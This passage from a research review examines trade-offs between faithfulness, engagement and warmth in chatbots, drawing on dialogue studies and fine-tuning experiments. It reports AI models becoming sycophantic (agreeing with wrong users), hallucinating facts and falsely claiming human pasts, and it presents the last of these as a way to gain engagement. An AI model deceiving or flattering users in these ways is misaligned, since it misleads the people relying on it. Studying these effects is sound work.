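The clearest evidence that faithfulness makes conversation less engaging comes from a program that became more faithful by copying. Dziri and colleagues audited the human conversations in Wizard of Wikipedia, then trained several programs on them. The same two linguists judged 200 replies from each program. GPT-2, an early language model, hallucinated in 81.2 per cent of its replies, compared with 62.0 per cent for the human speakers. A version of GPT-2 with control tokens hallucinated in 36.0 per cent.

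Control tokens are labels that researchers add to a model's input. During training, the labels describe features of each example reply, such as whether it has an impersonal voice, whether it shares many words with the Wikipedia snippet, and whether the snippet entails it. The model learns to match its replies to the labels. After training, the researchers add labels to each user message for the kind of reply they want, here an impersonal one that stays close to the snippet.

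The easiest way to satisfy those labels is to repeat the snippet, and the model often did. The linguists classed 42.0 per cent of its replies as faithful but "uncooperative", or unsuited to the conversation. Most of these copied much or all of the snippet. If the user who fears sharks asks such a program whether it surfs, it will recite the snippet's definition of surfing without answering the question or addressing the user's fear.

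Even so, the control tokens raised the share of replies that were both faithful and cooperative from 11.7 per cent for GPT-2 to 19.5 per cent, not far below the human speakers' 24.1 per cent. The model had mostly replaced hallucinated replies with copied ones. It is unclear whether users would mind, because the linguists applied the "uncooperative" label only to faithful replies. Many of GPT-2's hallucinated replies may also have ignored the user, and some may have been fun to read. The control tokens worked less well on the other two datasets, where the model still hallucinated in about two-thirds of its replies.

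Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, had people rate how well every reply fitted the conversation, whether or not it was faithful. Three annotators judged each model's replies in 100 conversations. Adding control tokens to the T5 model raised the share of replies attributable to the source from 88.0 to 90.7 per cent and lowered the score for fit from 0.761 to 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 1. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but the differences are small. The gain in attribution could easily be due to chance, and the loss of fit is of borderline statistical significance.

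Chawla and colleagues also showed how easily a program can raise one score while lowering the other. When they hid some of the conversation's words from T5, its replies became more faithful to the source but fitted the conversation less well. Hiding words in the source had the opposite effect. Other models, not people, scored the replies. A program that printed the whole source every time would get close to the maximum for faithfulness without using the user's message. Researchers who optimise faithfulness alone should therefore expect dull replies, but this doesn't mean that a reply can't be both faithful and lively.

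### What speakers add of their own

Evidence that people enjoy unsupported material comes from conversations between humans. In *Is a Knowledge-based Response Engaging?*, Kodama, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2023) studied Japanese conversations in which one person used a database to recommend a film to another. They sorted the content of each recommendation by whether it came from the database or from the speaker's own knowledge, experiences and opinions. Crowd workers then read 500 utterances and rated each from 1 to 5 on whether they would like to talk to the person who wrote it. Utterances with some of the speaker's own material averaged 3.31, and those without any averaged 3.07.

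Ratings of whole conversations follow the same pattern. The recommender's own content made up 12 per cent of what they said in the conversations the other person enjoyed least, and 22 per cent in those the other person enjoyed most. This is only a correlation, and a lively speaker may add more and also be better company for other reasons.

The speaker's own material includes true facts as well as opinions. In one example, the database names a film's two voice actors, and the human recommender adds that both are singers. That utterance scored 4.00, while a program's reply that only named the actors scored 2.33. The program could have made the same remark faithfully if the database had listed the actors' other work. Opinions can also come from a source. Utterances that drew on film reviews in the database scored 3.32, as high as those with the speaker's own material, while utterances that drew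 on plain facts such as the title or director scored 3.16. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is at most weak evidence that opinions from a source might work as well as personal ones.

### Programs that use Wikipedia

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the dataset of that name, tested whether access to knowledge makes a program more enjoyable to talk to. Crowd workers chatted with a program for three to five turns and then rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. The experiment involved 464 workers and 546 conversations, 100 of which were with a human partner instead of a program.

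Some of the programs wrote their own replies. Without access to Wikipedia, the best of these scored 2.11 on topics from its training data and 2.54 on new ones. With access, the scores rose to 2.92 and 2.93. Other programs chose each reply from sentences that people had written for the dataset. Access to Wikipedia raised their scores only from 3.33 to 3.43 on familiar topics and from 3.12 to 3.14 on new ones, and these gains could be due to chance.

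Knowledge therefore helped one kind of program and didn't harm the other. But Dinan and colleagues didn't count hallucinations, and a program can use knowledge without being faithful to it or to the conversation. In one sample, a user wants a showerhead with better water pressure. The program, which generated its own replies, responds that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers and goes on to discuss the transport of waste water.

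Comparing the two kinds of program gives some support to the idea of a trade-off. The programs that chose human-written replies were better liked than those that wrote their own, and they used less of the wording of the relevant Wikipedia article. Human partners used the least of all and were liked the most, at 4.13 on familiar topics. In the published samples, one of the reply-choosing programs tells a user that it owns a Kindle and tells another that it makes its togas out of bed sheets. Neither claim can be true of a program, but both users happily continue the conversation. However, because people wrote these replies, they are also more fluent than anything a program could write in 2018, so the ratings don't show how much of the appeal came from the invented details and how much from the better prose.

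*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most direct tests because it measured engagement and hallucination on the same replies. The team gave BART a component that searches Wikipedia for passages relevant to the conversation and adds them to the model's input. Researchers from the team's own lab then judged 100 replies from each version. They marked whether a reply engaged them and made them want to continue, and whether any of it was factually incorrect. The table shows four of the nine versions.

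| Version of BART | Replies with false information | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| Search, fewest errors | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Search, least engaging | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| Search, most engaging | 21.0% | 85.0% |

Shuster and colleagues concluded that factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability. They acknowledged slight drops in engagement, which they attributed to some versions relying too heavily on retrieved passages. With only 100 replies per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so the gap between 85.5 and 78.0 per cent could be due to chance. The gap between 85.5 and 71.2 per cent is less likely to be due to chance.

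The results as a whole show some sign of a trade-off. All eight versions with search were rated less engaging than the one without, and among the eight, those that made more errors tended to be more engaging (a correlation of about 0.66). Eight versions are too few to be confident about this. But the most engaging of them made less than a third as many errors as plain BART and scored half a percentage point lower on engagement. That version ran a separate search for each recent turn of the conversation, drafted a reply from each set of results and kept the best-scoring draft. Shuster and colleagues wanted to prevent the program from dwelling on a single topic, which they thought would make it "excessively boring".

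Raters found most of plain BART's replies engaging, even though about two-thirds contained a mistake. They were well placed to notice mistakes because they could see the human speaker's reply and the Wikipedia text it drew on. Errors apparently did little to make an individual reply less engaging, at least for people who had no stake in the answer.

### Friendliness without false facts

Shuster and colleagues may have found a smaller loss of engagement than the control-token studies because they defined hallucination differently. When a user calls the footballer Thierry Henry an all-time favourite, plain BART replies that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. A version with search replies that it loves him too and that he was born in 1977. The raters were looking for false facts, so they did not count "I love him too!" as an error. Under the definition that Dziri and colleagues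 used, it is a hallucination, because no Wikipedia passage supports it. Searching Wikipedia corrected the birth date without removing the friendliness, while the control tokens discouraged friendly remarks as well as false facts, because they favoured an impersonal voice.

This difference also complicates using Wizard of Wikipedia to test faithfulness because, as *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* (2024) points out, its human speakers were supposed to be engaging. For that study, crowd workers labelled conversational text by, among other things, whether anyone needs to judge its factual correctness. A developer could use such labels to check the date of Henry's birth without also checking the expressions of enthusiasm.

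### Rewriting the conversations

FaithDial is a harder test because Dziri and colleagues tried to keep conversations engaging while removing unsupported opinions as well as unsupported facts. They trained ten crowd workers to edit replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers had to paraphrase the snippet instead of copying it, and expand bland replies such as "That's nice". If the snippet did not answer the user's question, the reply had to admit this and then present what the snippet did contain in an engaging way.

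Workers changed 84.7 per cent of the wizards' replies. The researchers counted 20.9 per cent of the original replies as faithful. Three new workers judged 94.4 per cent of a sample of 500 edited replies to be faithful.

In the conversation about surfing, for example, the original wizard claims to love surfing and mentions a hidden cove near home with great waves. The edited wizard admits to being a bot and introduces the definition of surfing with "did you know". The user then asks whether there are waves anywhere other than the ocean, and the wizard describes the standing waves found in lakes and rivers. Both versions end with the wizard asking whether the user has ever watched people surf.

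For someone who is afraid of sharks, a suggestion about lakes and rivers is more useful than a fictitious cove. But the editor also wrote the user's question about lakes and rivers. The user had originally asked where the wizard liked to surf, which no longer made sense once the wizard was a bot. The next snippet happened to mention lakes and rivers, so the editor replaced the question with one the bot could answer from it. Workers changed 28.1 per cent of the users' messages in this way. A real user who learned that the wizard was a bot might have asked something the snippet did not cover, or lost interest.

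Dziri and colleagues then trained versions of T5 on either the original or the edited conversations. Three people judged whether each of 200 replies per version was faithful. They rated the replies they found faithful from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness (how well the reply responded to the user) and engagingness (how well it prompted a response and moved the conversation forward).

| Version of T5 | Trained on | Hallucinated replies | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
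|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| With control tokens | Original conversations | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| Plain | FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| With control tokens | FaithDial | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| With contrastive training | FaithDial | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Contrastive training shows the model a faithful reply alongside several unfaithful ones, some made by swapping names or verbs in the snippet, and rewards it for telling them apart. The resulting model had the lowest hallucination rate and the highest ratings, but control tokens lowered engagingness with both sets of training data. This fits the explanation that copying, rather than faithfulness itself, makes replies dull.

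However, the ratings cannot show that faithful replies are more engaging than hallucinated ones, because the annotators did not rate the hallucinated ones. Only about 40 per cent of the replies from the plain model trained on the original conversations qualified for a rating, compared with more than 70 per cent for the one trained on FaithDial. In a published sample, the user asks whether the program has ever considered becoming a paramedic. A version trained on the original conversations claims to be a nurse who finds hospital work tiring. A version trained on FaithDial says that it can't be a paramedic because it is a bot, then explains what paramedics do. Some users might well prefer the first reply.

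Another difficulty is that the editors had to support further discussion by asking questions and inviting the user's opinions, which count as engaging under the raters' definition. To separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of livelier writing, the researchers would have needed a third set of conversations, edited by the same workers to be engaging but with no rule about the source. The results do show that writers can follow a strict faithfulness rule and still produce training data that makes a model's faithful replies better.

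Dziri and colleagues also tested the model trained on FaithDial on three other datasets, comparing it with models trained on those datasets. It hallucinated less on all three. Its engagingness score was higher on Wizard of Wikipedia (2.78 against 1.39) and CMU-DoG (2.14 against 1.57) but lower on TopicalChat (2.20 against 2.56). The paper's text describes a fall on both CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, but its figures show a rise on CMU-DoG. The model was also rated less cooperative on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, so its ability to hold a faithful conversation did not fully carry over to new settings.

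Training on FaithDial taught models how to respond when the source has no answer, a skill that matters in ordinary chat. On 200 such questions, annotators judged 83.2 per cent of replies from the model with contrastive training to be appropriate, compared with 33.3 per cent from a model trained on the original conversations.

### Choosing words differently

Developers can also address the problem by changing how a model chooses words, which doesn't require retraining. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling picks at random from the more likely ones. Greedy replies tend to stay close to the source but sound stiff, whereas sampled replies are more varied but more often unfaithful.

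Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, propose a method called collaborative decoding. At each step, the model calculates one set of probabilities with the source passage in its input and another without it. If a word has probability p₁ with the passage and p₀ without it, its combined score is proportional to

**p₁^α × p₀^(1 − α).**

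The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours the passage. It rises when the model is more confident with the passage than without it, and when the two sets of probabilities disagree. With the settings that worked best, α is 0.75 if the model is equally confident either way and the probabilities agree. This weighting is meant to let the model use its own natural phrasing where this doesn't conflict with the passage.

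In one of the paper's examples, the passage says that Michael Jordan played 15 seasons, but the model would answer 14 from memory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these are the only two candidates and that the model gives 15 a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.2 without it. The formulas then give an α of about 0.7, and after the scores are combined and rescaled, 14 is still more likely, at about 53 per cent to 47. For such cases, a second step raises the scores of words that closely match the passage, which can make the model choose 15.

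Yang and colleagues tested the method on FaithDial with several models. The table shows results for three sizes of one of them, Qwen-2.5, where 3B means three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Another model judged what percentage of replies were faithful. The creativity score is higher when a reply uses words from the passage without copying long stretches of it.

| Model size | Method | Faithful replies | Creativity |
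|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Greedy | 90.5% | 37.6 |
| 3B | Sampling | 85.4% | 45.9 |
| 3B | Collaborative | 92.9% | 37.0 |
| 7B | Greedy | 91.2% | 40.5 |
| 7B | Sampling | 88.7% | 45.5 |
| 7B | Collaborative | 92.8% | 40.8 |
| 14B | Greedy | 91.9% | 39.3 |
| 14B | Sampling | 91.6% | 43.8 |
| 14B | Collaborative | 92.6% | 39.6 |

Collaborative decoding was the most faithful method at every size, but its creativity score was about the same as greedy decoding's and well below sampling's. It improved faithfulness over greedy decoding without reducing creativity, which is a weaker result than the paper's title implies. It also matched or beat greedy decoding on variety of vocabulary and fit with the conversation.

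The effect of model size may be the more important result. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered faithfulness by 5.1 percentage points in the smallest model but by only 0.3 in the largest, whose creativity still rose by 4.5 points. The conflict between faithful and lively wording therefore seems to be partly a weakness of small models. The leading chatbots of 2026 are far more capable than any of these three, so the conflict may be small for them, though these figures are not enough to confirm that.

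Yang and colleagues also asked five people to compare replies to 200 FaithDial examples, this time with a version of Llama 2 generating the replies. The annotators chose collaborative decoding 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding for naturalness and 1.25 times as often for creativity, and also found it more faithful. They did not rate engagement separately, and a natural, creative reply can still be boring if its facts are dull.

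Choosing better facts is another way to hold a user's interest. In *Enhancing Coherence and Interestingness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Onozeki and Inaba (2025) change how a model selects knowledge so that it favours interesting material that also fits the conversation. They warn that selecting for interest alone can make replies incoherent and put users off. Such a model could tell the surfer something surprising about waves without having to invent a cove.

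### Hallucinations as stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, take a more positive view of hallucination, arguing that people use stories to make sense of things and to communicate, and that hallucinated text is more story-like. They scored each text's "narrativity" as the probability that it is a story, estimated by a classifier trained on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. In FaithDial's data, original replies labelled as hallucinated averaged 0.620, partly hallucinated replies 0.606 and the rest 0.518.

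This finding is plausible, since "there's a hidden cove near me" starts a story in a way that a definition of surfing doesn't. But human speakers wrote those replies, so the result mainly shows that people tell more stories when they stop relying on the snippet. The comparison group also included bland replies such as "That's nice", which would tend to lower its average. On the HaluEval dataset, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the gap almost disappeared (0.655 against 0.638).

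Sui and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone found the more story-like replies interesting. They tested whether such replies were more coherent, again using a model as the judge. The link was statistically significant, as even tiny effects tend to be with 65,287 observations, but its pseudo R-squared was 0.004. On this measure, 0 means no predictive power, so a reply's narrativity barely predicts its coherence. The study suggests that stories are worth having in conversation, but it offers little evidence that they need to be false.

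### Chat without a supplied source

The survey's strongest claim is about open-domain chat, where there is usually no passage. In most of the experiments above, the user wants to learn about a topic, and most of the raters judged single replies. Two older studies of scripted characters are closer to open chat. Neither counted hallucinations, but both examined programs' claims to have lived a human life, a kind of falsehood that is common in open chat.

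Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues (2016), in *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?*, had 60 people hold get-to-know-you conversations with on-screen characters. Each person asked ten ice-breaker questions, such as whether the character played sports, and answered the same questions in return. Some characters had an invented human past and others were openly artificial. When asked about meeting a celebrity, a character with a human past describes queuing at college for the autograph of the American football player Hines Ward, who missed his flight to stay with his fans. In the artificial version, Ward misses his flight to keep talking to the character, which has logs of the conversation instead of an autograph.

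Each participant met one character that told stories about itself and another that told stories about somebody else. On a five-point rapport scale, characters that talked about themselves averaged 3.61 and the others 3.42. This advantage appeared only when the characters had a human past. On a second, shorter scale, the advantage did not depend on the character's identity, and participants showed no significant overall preference for human characters over artificial ones. An invented human past may make personal stories more effective, but the study doesn't show that people liked the honest characters any less. With only 20 people in each group, it could have missed a modest difference.

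*Engagement vs. Deceit* (Bickmore, Schulman and Yin, 2009) found a clearer benefit from a false claim. In a randomised experiment, a virtual exercise counsellor talked to users daily and told them inspiring life stories, which it presented to some users as its own and to others as someone else's. According to Gilani and colleagues' summary, the first group was more likely to talk to the counsellor and enjoyed the stories more, but was not significantly more likely to find the counsellor dishonest.

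This is the best evidence that a program can gain engagement by saying something untrue. The two groups differed only in whose life the stories were supposed to describe, and the researchers followed users over time instead of asking about a single reply. The falsehood was unusual, however, because users could see that they were talking to a program, and a counsellor with a fictional past could still give accurate advice about exercising safely. Neither study varied the character's warmth, as later chatbot experiments have, or how often it got ordinary facts wrong.

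## Experiments that make chatbots warmer and measure their accuracy

Developers also try to make chatbots appealing by making them warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that companion apps such as Replika offer friendship and romance. A program can be friendly without saying anything false, so warmth might seem a safer way to hold a user's interest than an invented surfing cove. Recent experiments test this by making models warmer and counting how many questions they get wrong.

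Most of these experiments measure factuality, not faithfulness, because the models answer from memory. The results are relevant to open-domain chat, but they can't show whether a warm model would misreport a document.

*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) is an exception because it measures faithfulness. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit healthcare replies to make them more empathetic. Edits that modestly increased empathy preserved over 90 per cent of the facts. When the researchers asked for extreme empathy, the replies nearly doubled in length. Precision, the share of their facts that the original supported, fell by 13 percentage points, but recall, the share of the original facts that they kept, stayed stable. The model apparently kept the original content and added unsupported material.

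### Training on warm answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) first reported their experiment in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and *Nature* published the revised version in April 2026. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in the voice of a close, caring friend without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models (trained finished models a little further) on the rewritten conversations. The smallest model was Llama-3.1-8B and the largest was GPT-4o.

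The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo) and 4.9 on general knowledge (TriviaQA). After allowing for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

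The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. None of the four averages reaches 10, so that range seems to describe particular models in the hardest conditions rather than the typical effect.

The accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed deference to the model. Warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users who were wrong. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, and 12.1 when the user also made an emotional remark.

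These figures barely changed between the preprint and the *Nature* article. The preprint reported an increase of 5.2 points on Disinfo. It also reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap, because it compared 11.9 with a baseline of 6.8, which matches the plain average of the four tests. The *Nature* article makes the fairer comparison, with the adjusted baseline of 7.43, and reports a 60 per cent increase.

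Two sample replies in the preprint show errors that such scores can miss. Asked which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in, a warm model correctly names Algeria, then adds as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He grew up in Algeria and left as a teenager, but a judge who checked only the country would pass the answer. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, another warm model apologises for an earlier mix-up, thanks the user for pointing it out, and names John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. The reply also misrepresents the conversation, because the question doesn't mention a mix-up.

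### Checks for other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training text contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for explanations other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. On a test of broad knowledge, only Llama-3.1-8B got worse, by 8.6 points. Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points.

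In the most informative check, the researchers had GPT-4o make the rewritten conversations cold (direct, concise and unemotional) and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold and warm models differed significantly in 79 per cent of the conditions tested. The preprint had reported about 90 per cent, based on two models.

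GPT-4o, the model added for *Nature*, provides a weaker control than the other two models. Its cold training was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate than for its warm training. Each example therefore changed the model less, and this alone might have done less damage to its accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried telling three models to be warm instead of training them to be. They put this request in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less and not consistently.

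### The same conversations without the warmth

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied with *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the experiment needs a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. A little algebra shows why a cold control isn't enough. Let F be the change in accuracy from training on the conversations as they stand, and let W and C be the further changes from making the answers warm or cold. If these effects simply add up, then

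**warm model − original model = F + W**

**cold model − original model = F + C.**

A cold model that is as accurate as the original shows only that F + C is zero. Both could be zero, or training on the conversations could lower accuracy by 5 points and the direct style could raise it by 5. In the second case, 5 points of the warm model's losses would come from the conversations rather than from warmth. Training on the unaltered answers measures F by itself.

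Shi and colleagues used 15,870 ShareGPT conversations to train three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on the original answers, on warm answers, and on "adaptive" answers whose tone depended on the type of request. The table shows the share of questions each model got right or, for MASK, answered honestly. MASK, the benchmark that includes Disinfo, pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true, for instance by requesting an article that "proves" the Moon landing was a hoax.

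| Test | Model | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
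| MASK | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| MASK | Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| MASK | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Llama's scores fell by 0.09 on TruthfulQA and 0.16 on MASK without any warm rewriting. Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to the mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions.

Subtracting the "original answers" column from the "warm answers" column gives an estimate of W. Across the six TruthfulQA and TriviaQA rows, the estimate averages slightly above zero, so warmth didn't reduce accuracy overall in this experiment. Warmth lowered Llama's and Qwen3's TriviaQA scores by 4 points each, but with 500 questions, gaps of that size may be due to chance. Mismatch doesn't explain everything either, since training on the same conversations doubled Qwen3's score on MASK.

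### Signs that warmth still has a cost

Some of the reply's other results fit its title less well. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warm system prompt from the earlier study, its TriviaQA score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. They hadn't trained the model, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the drop.

The scoring method might explain why the first prompt lowered the TriviaQA score more. TriviaQA required an exact match with the expected answer, and Shi and colleagues warn that this penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Another of their prompts told the model to make emotional connection its highest priority. It produced more empathetic replies than the first prompt (4.73 against 4.34 out of 5 on counselling questions) but lowered the TriviaQA score only to 0.720. If warmth itself reduced accuracy, the more empathetic prompt should have lowered the score more.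 The first prompt also asks for an informal style and conversational asides, which may have kept correct answers from matching exactly.

The first prompt did not hurt Llama's TriviaQA score, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 0.743 to 0.579 and its MedQA score from 0.550 to 0.426. The latter two tests had the model choose from listed answers, so rewording is a less likely cause of the drops, though a chatty reply might still fail to give its choice in the required form.

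Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Warm training on this set left TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged, as the mismatch explanation predicts. But MASK scores fell for all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen3 and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. They did not build a version of this set with a neutral tone, so the warmth or something else in the examples could have caused the drop.

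They also used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen model mainly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 0.06. They ran this trial once, again without a neutral control.

### Setting the tone by type of request

The answers used for adaptive training were direct for factual questions, mathematics and code, firm when the user was mistaken, and professional for medical, legal and other high-stakes topics. They were warm only for emotional or personal requests.

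With the ShareGPT conversations, adaptive training gave every model its best MASK score, but factual recall got worse, with TriviaQA scores falling by between 0.05 and 0.12. All three models also became less empathetic than before training. The smaller set gave a better balance. TriviaQA rose slightly for Llama and Qwen3 and fell by 0.04 for DeepSeek, while empathy rose slightly for Llama and DeepSeek. MASK scores were 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62, all higher than with warm training.

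The two versions of the smaller set answered the same requests, so the manner of answering evidently affected honesty. But manner is hard to separate from content, because a firm answer to a mistaken user contains a correction, which a warm answer might soften or leave out. Adaptive training may have helped because the models practised disagreeing, not because they were less friendly.

Shi and colleagues chose the tone for each example in the smaller set by the dataset it came from, which is a crude guide to real conversation. A frightened swimmer who asks about sharks, for example, needs both reassurance and an accurate answer. To test such cases, they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. On TriviaQA, the remarks lowered Llama's score by 4 points without warm training and 5 points with it, and DeepSeek's by 4 points and 1 point respectively. Emotion made recall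 worse, but warm training on the smaller set did not consistently increase the loss, contrary to what the earlier study would suggest.

### Why the two studies disagree

The control conditions differ in more than the wording of the answers.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control answers | Cold rewrites | Original answers |
| Models in the control | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8B |
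| Training | 1,617 conversations, twice | 15,870 conversations, once |
| TruthfulQA | Free answers, scored by GPT-4o | Choice between two answers |
| Accuracy of control models | From 3 points lower to 13 higher | Mostly lower, by up to 27 points |

Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations as the earlier study did, and small models may be easier to damage. The largest loss was 27 points in DeepSeek's mathematics score, whereas the warm models in the earlier study kept their mathematical ability. The training in the reply therefore probably did more general harm, and its estimate of F may be too high for the earlier experiment. However, the earlier study did not run its cold control on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that both teams trained to be warm.

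Their measures of sycophancy aren't comparable either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested wrong answers to factual questions, while Shi and colleagues asked about philosophy, politics and research opinions, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have answered the reply as of early December 2026. In their *Nature* article, published about six months before the reply, they concede that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. Shi and colleagues cite only the preprint.

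The LessWrong post *emergent sycophancy* describes a small independent experiment that did include a control with no added warmth or coldness. GPT-4o wrote new answers to 2,500 ShareGPT questions, then produced warm and cold versions of them. Models trained on the warm versions went along with a simulated user's delusions more than models trained on the original answers, and models trained on the cold versions did so less. This suggests that tone itself has some effect, but the main test used only nine conversation scripts and didn't measure factual accuracy. The author also struggled to reproduce the earlier study's sycophancy result without access to its code or data.

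### An experiment that would separate tone from training data

A decisive test would have one model rewrite every answer in neutral, warm and cold versions of equal length, and people would check that the facts had not changed. The neutral version is needed because ShareGPT's original answers came from an older ChatGPT, so they differ from GPT-4o's rewrites in more than tone. Researchers would then train the same small and large models on each version several times and score free-text answers for meaning instead of exact wording. The difference between the warm and neutral models would estimate W directly. Repeating this with training data that resembles the tests would show whether warmth lowers accuracy only when the training data and tests differ.

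The scoring must not count friendliness as an error. *FIGS* (2026) provides 50 pairs of replies for checking this. The replies in each pair share a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches a justified conclusion and the other merely agrees with the user. *FIGS* also gives examples of warm but critical replies that an existing scorer wrongly flagged as sycophantic.

Researchers could also change the tone without any training text. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity while it was generating a reply. Steering towards warmth raised the warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5 against 85.0. However, the main experiments used Llama 2 7B, an old model already so sycophantic that a small increase in warmth could hardly make it more so. The study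 didn't test whether the added warmth affected factual accuracy. Testing the steered model on TriviaQA or TruthfulQA questions would show whether a warmer tone alone reduces accuracy.

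## What users accept and what happens in deployed products

Counting a warm model's errors doesn't show whether its users would notice them or mind them. Let n be the share of a program's errors that users notice, and r the share of noticed errors that make them reject the answer. Users then reject

**n × r**

of all errors. If this comes to 10 per cent, they may be noticing every error and letting nine in ten pass, which is tolerance. They may instead be noticing one error in ten and rejecting it every time, which is strictness combined with poor detection. Ratings and complaints usually reveal only the product of n and r, so studies of users are most informative when they separate the two.

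### Choosing between answers with the source in view

In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) showed people the correct Wikipedia passage and asked them to choose between answers. The questions came from TopiOCQA, a collection of conversations in which one person asks a series of factual questions. A specialist program trained on such conversations searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The alternatives were answers from GPT-3 with the same search, GPT-3 without search, and a human.

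Two annotators first judged 500 answers from each. They counted an answer as faithful if the passage supported it and it answered the question. For example, "Castellano" would fail as an answer to a question about the capital of Spain, even if the word appeared in the passage. Crowd workers then compared the specialist's answers with those of each alternative on 250 examples, with five workers per example choosing one answer, both or neither.

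| Alternative to the specialist | Unfaithful among all its answers | How often workers chose it | How often they chose the specialist | Unfaithful among its chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with search | 60.4% | 70% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-3 from memory | 78.0% | 45% | 43% | 66% |
| Human | 7.0% | 74% | 46% | 6% |

Chiesurin and colleagues conclude that workers preferred unfaithful answers to faithful ones, noting that almost half of the chosen answers from GPT-3 with search were unfaithful. But 60.4 per cent of the system's answers were unfaithful. If the 250 examples workers judged had the same mix as the 500, workers chose about 93 per cent of the faithful answers and 56 per cent of the unfaithful ones, so they favoured faithfulness. If the 250 had instead been split equally, the figures would be 73 and 68 per cent, which would show little preference.

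Style clearly mattered too. On the first assumption, workers chose GPT-3's unfaithful answers slightly more often than the specialist's faithful ones (56 per cent against 49). GPT-3 with search mostly wrote full sentences and averaged 24 words per answer, while the specialist averaged nine and often gave only a fragment. Brevity can't have been the specialist's only problem, because the human answers were nearly as short and workers liked them best.

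The workers' tolerance is harder to judge. They earned 29 cents per task and had no use for the answers, so some may not have read the passage closely. Others may have noticed the unsupported material and liked it. Chiesurin and colleagues often saw extra information that could have been true, but they did not check it against other sources. Any worker who chose an answer because it added a correct date accepted a factual hallucination.

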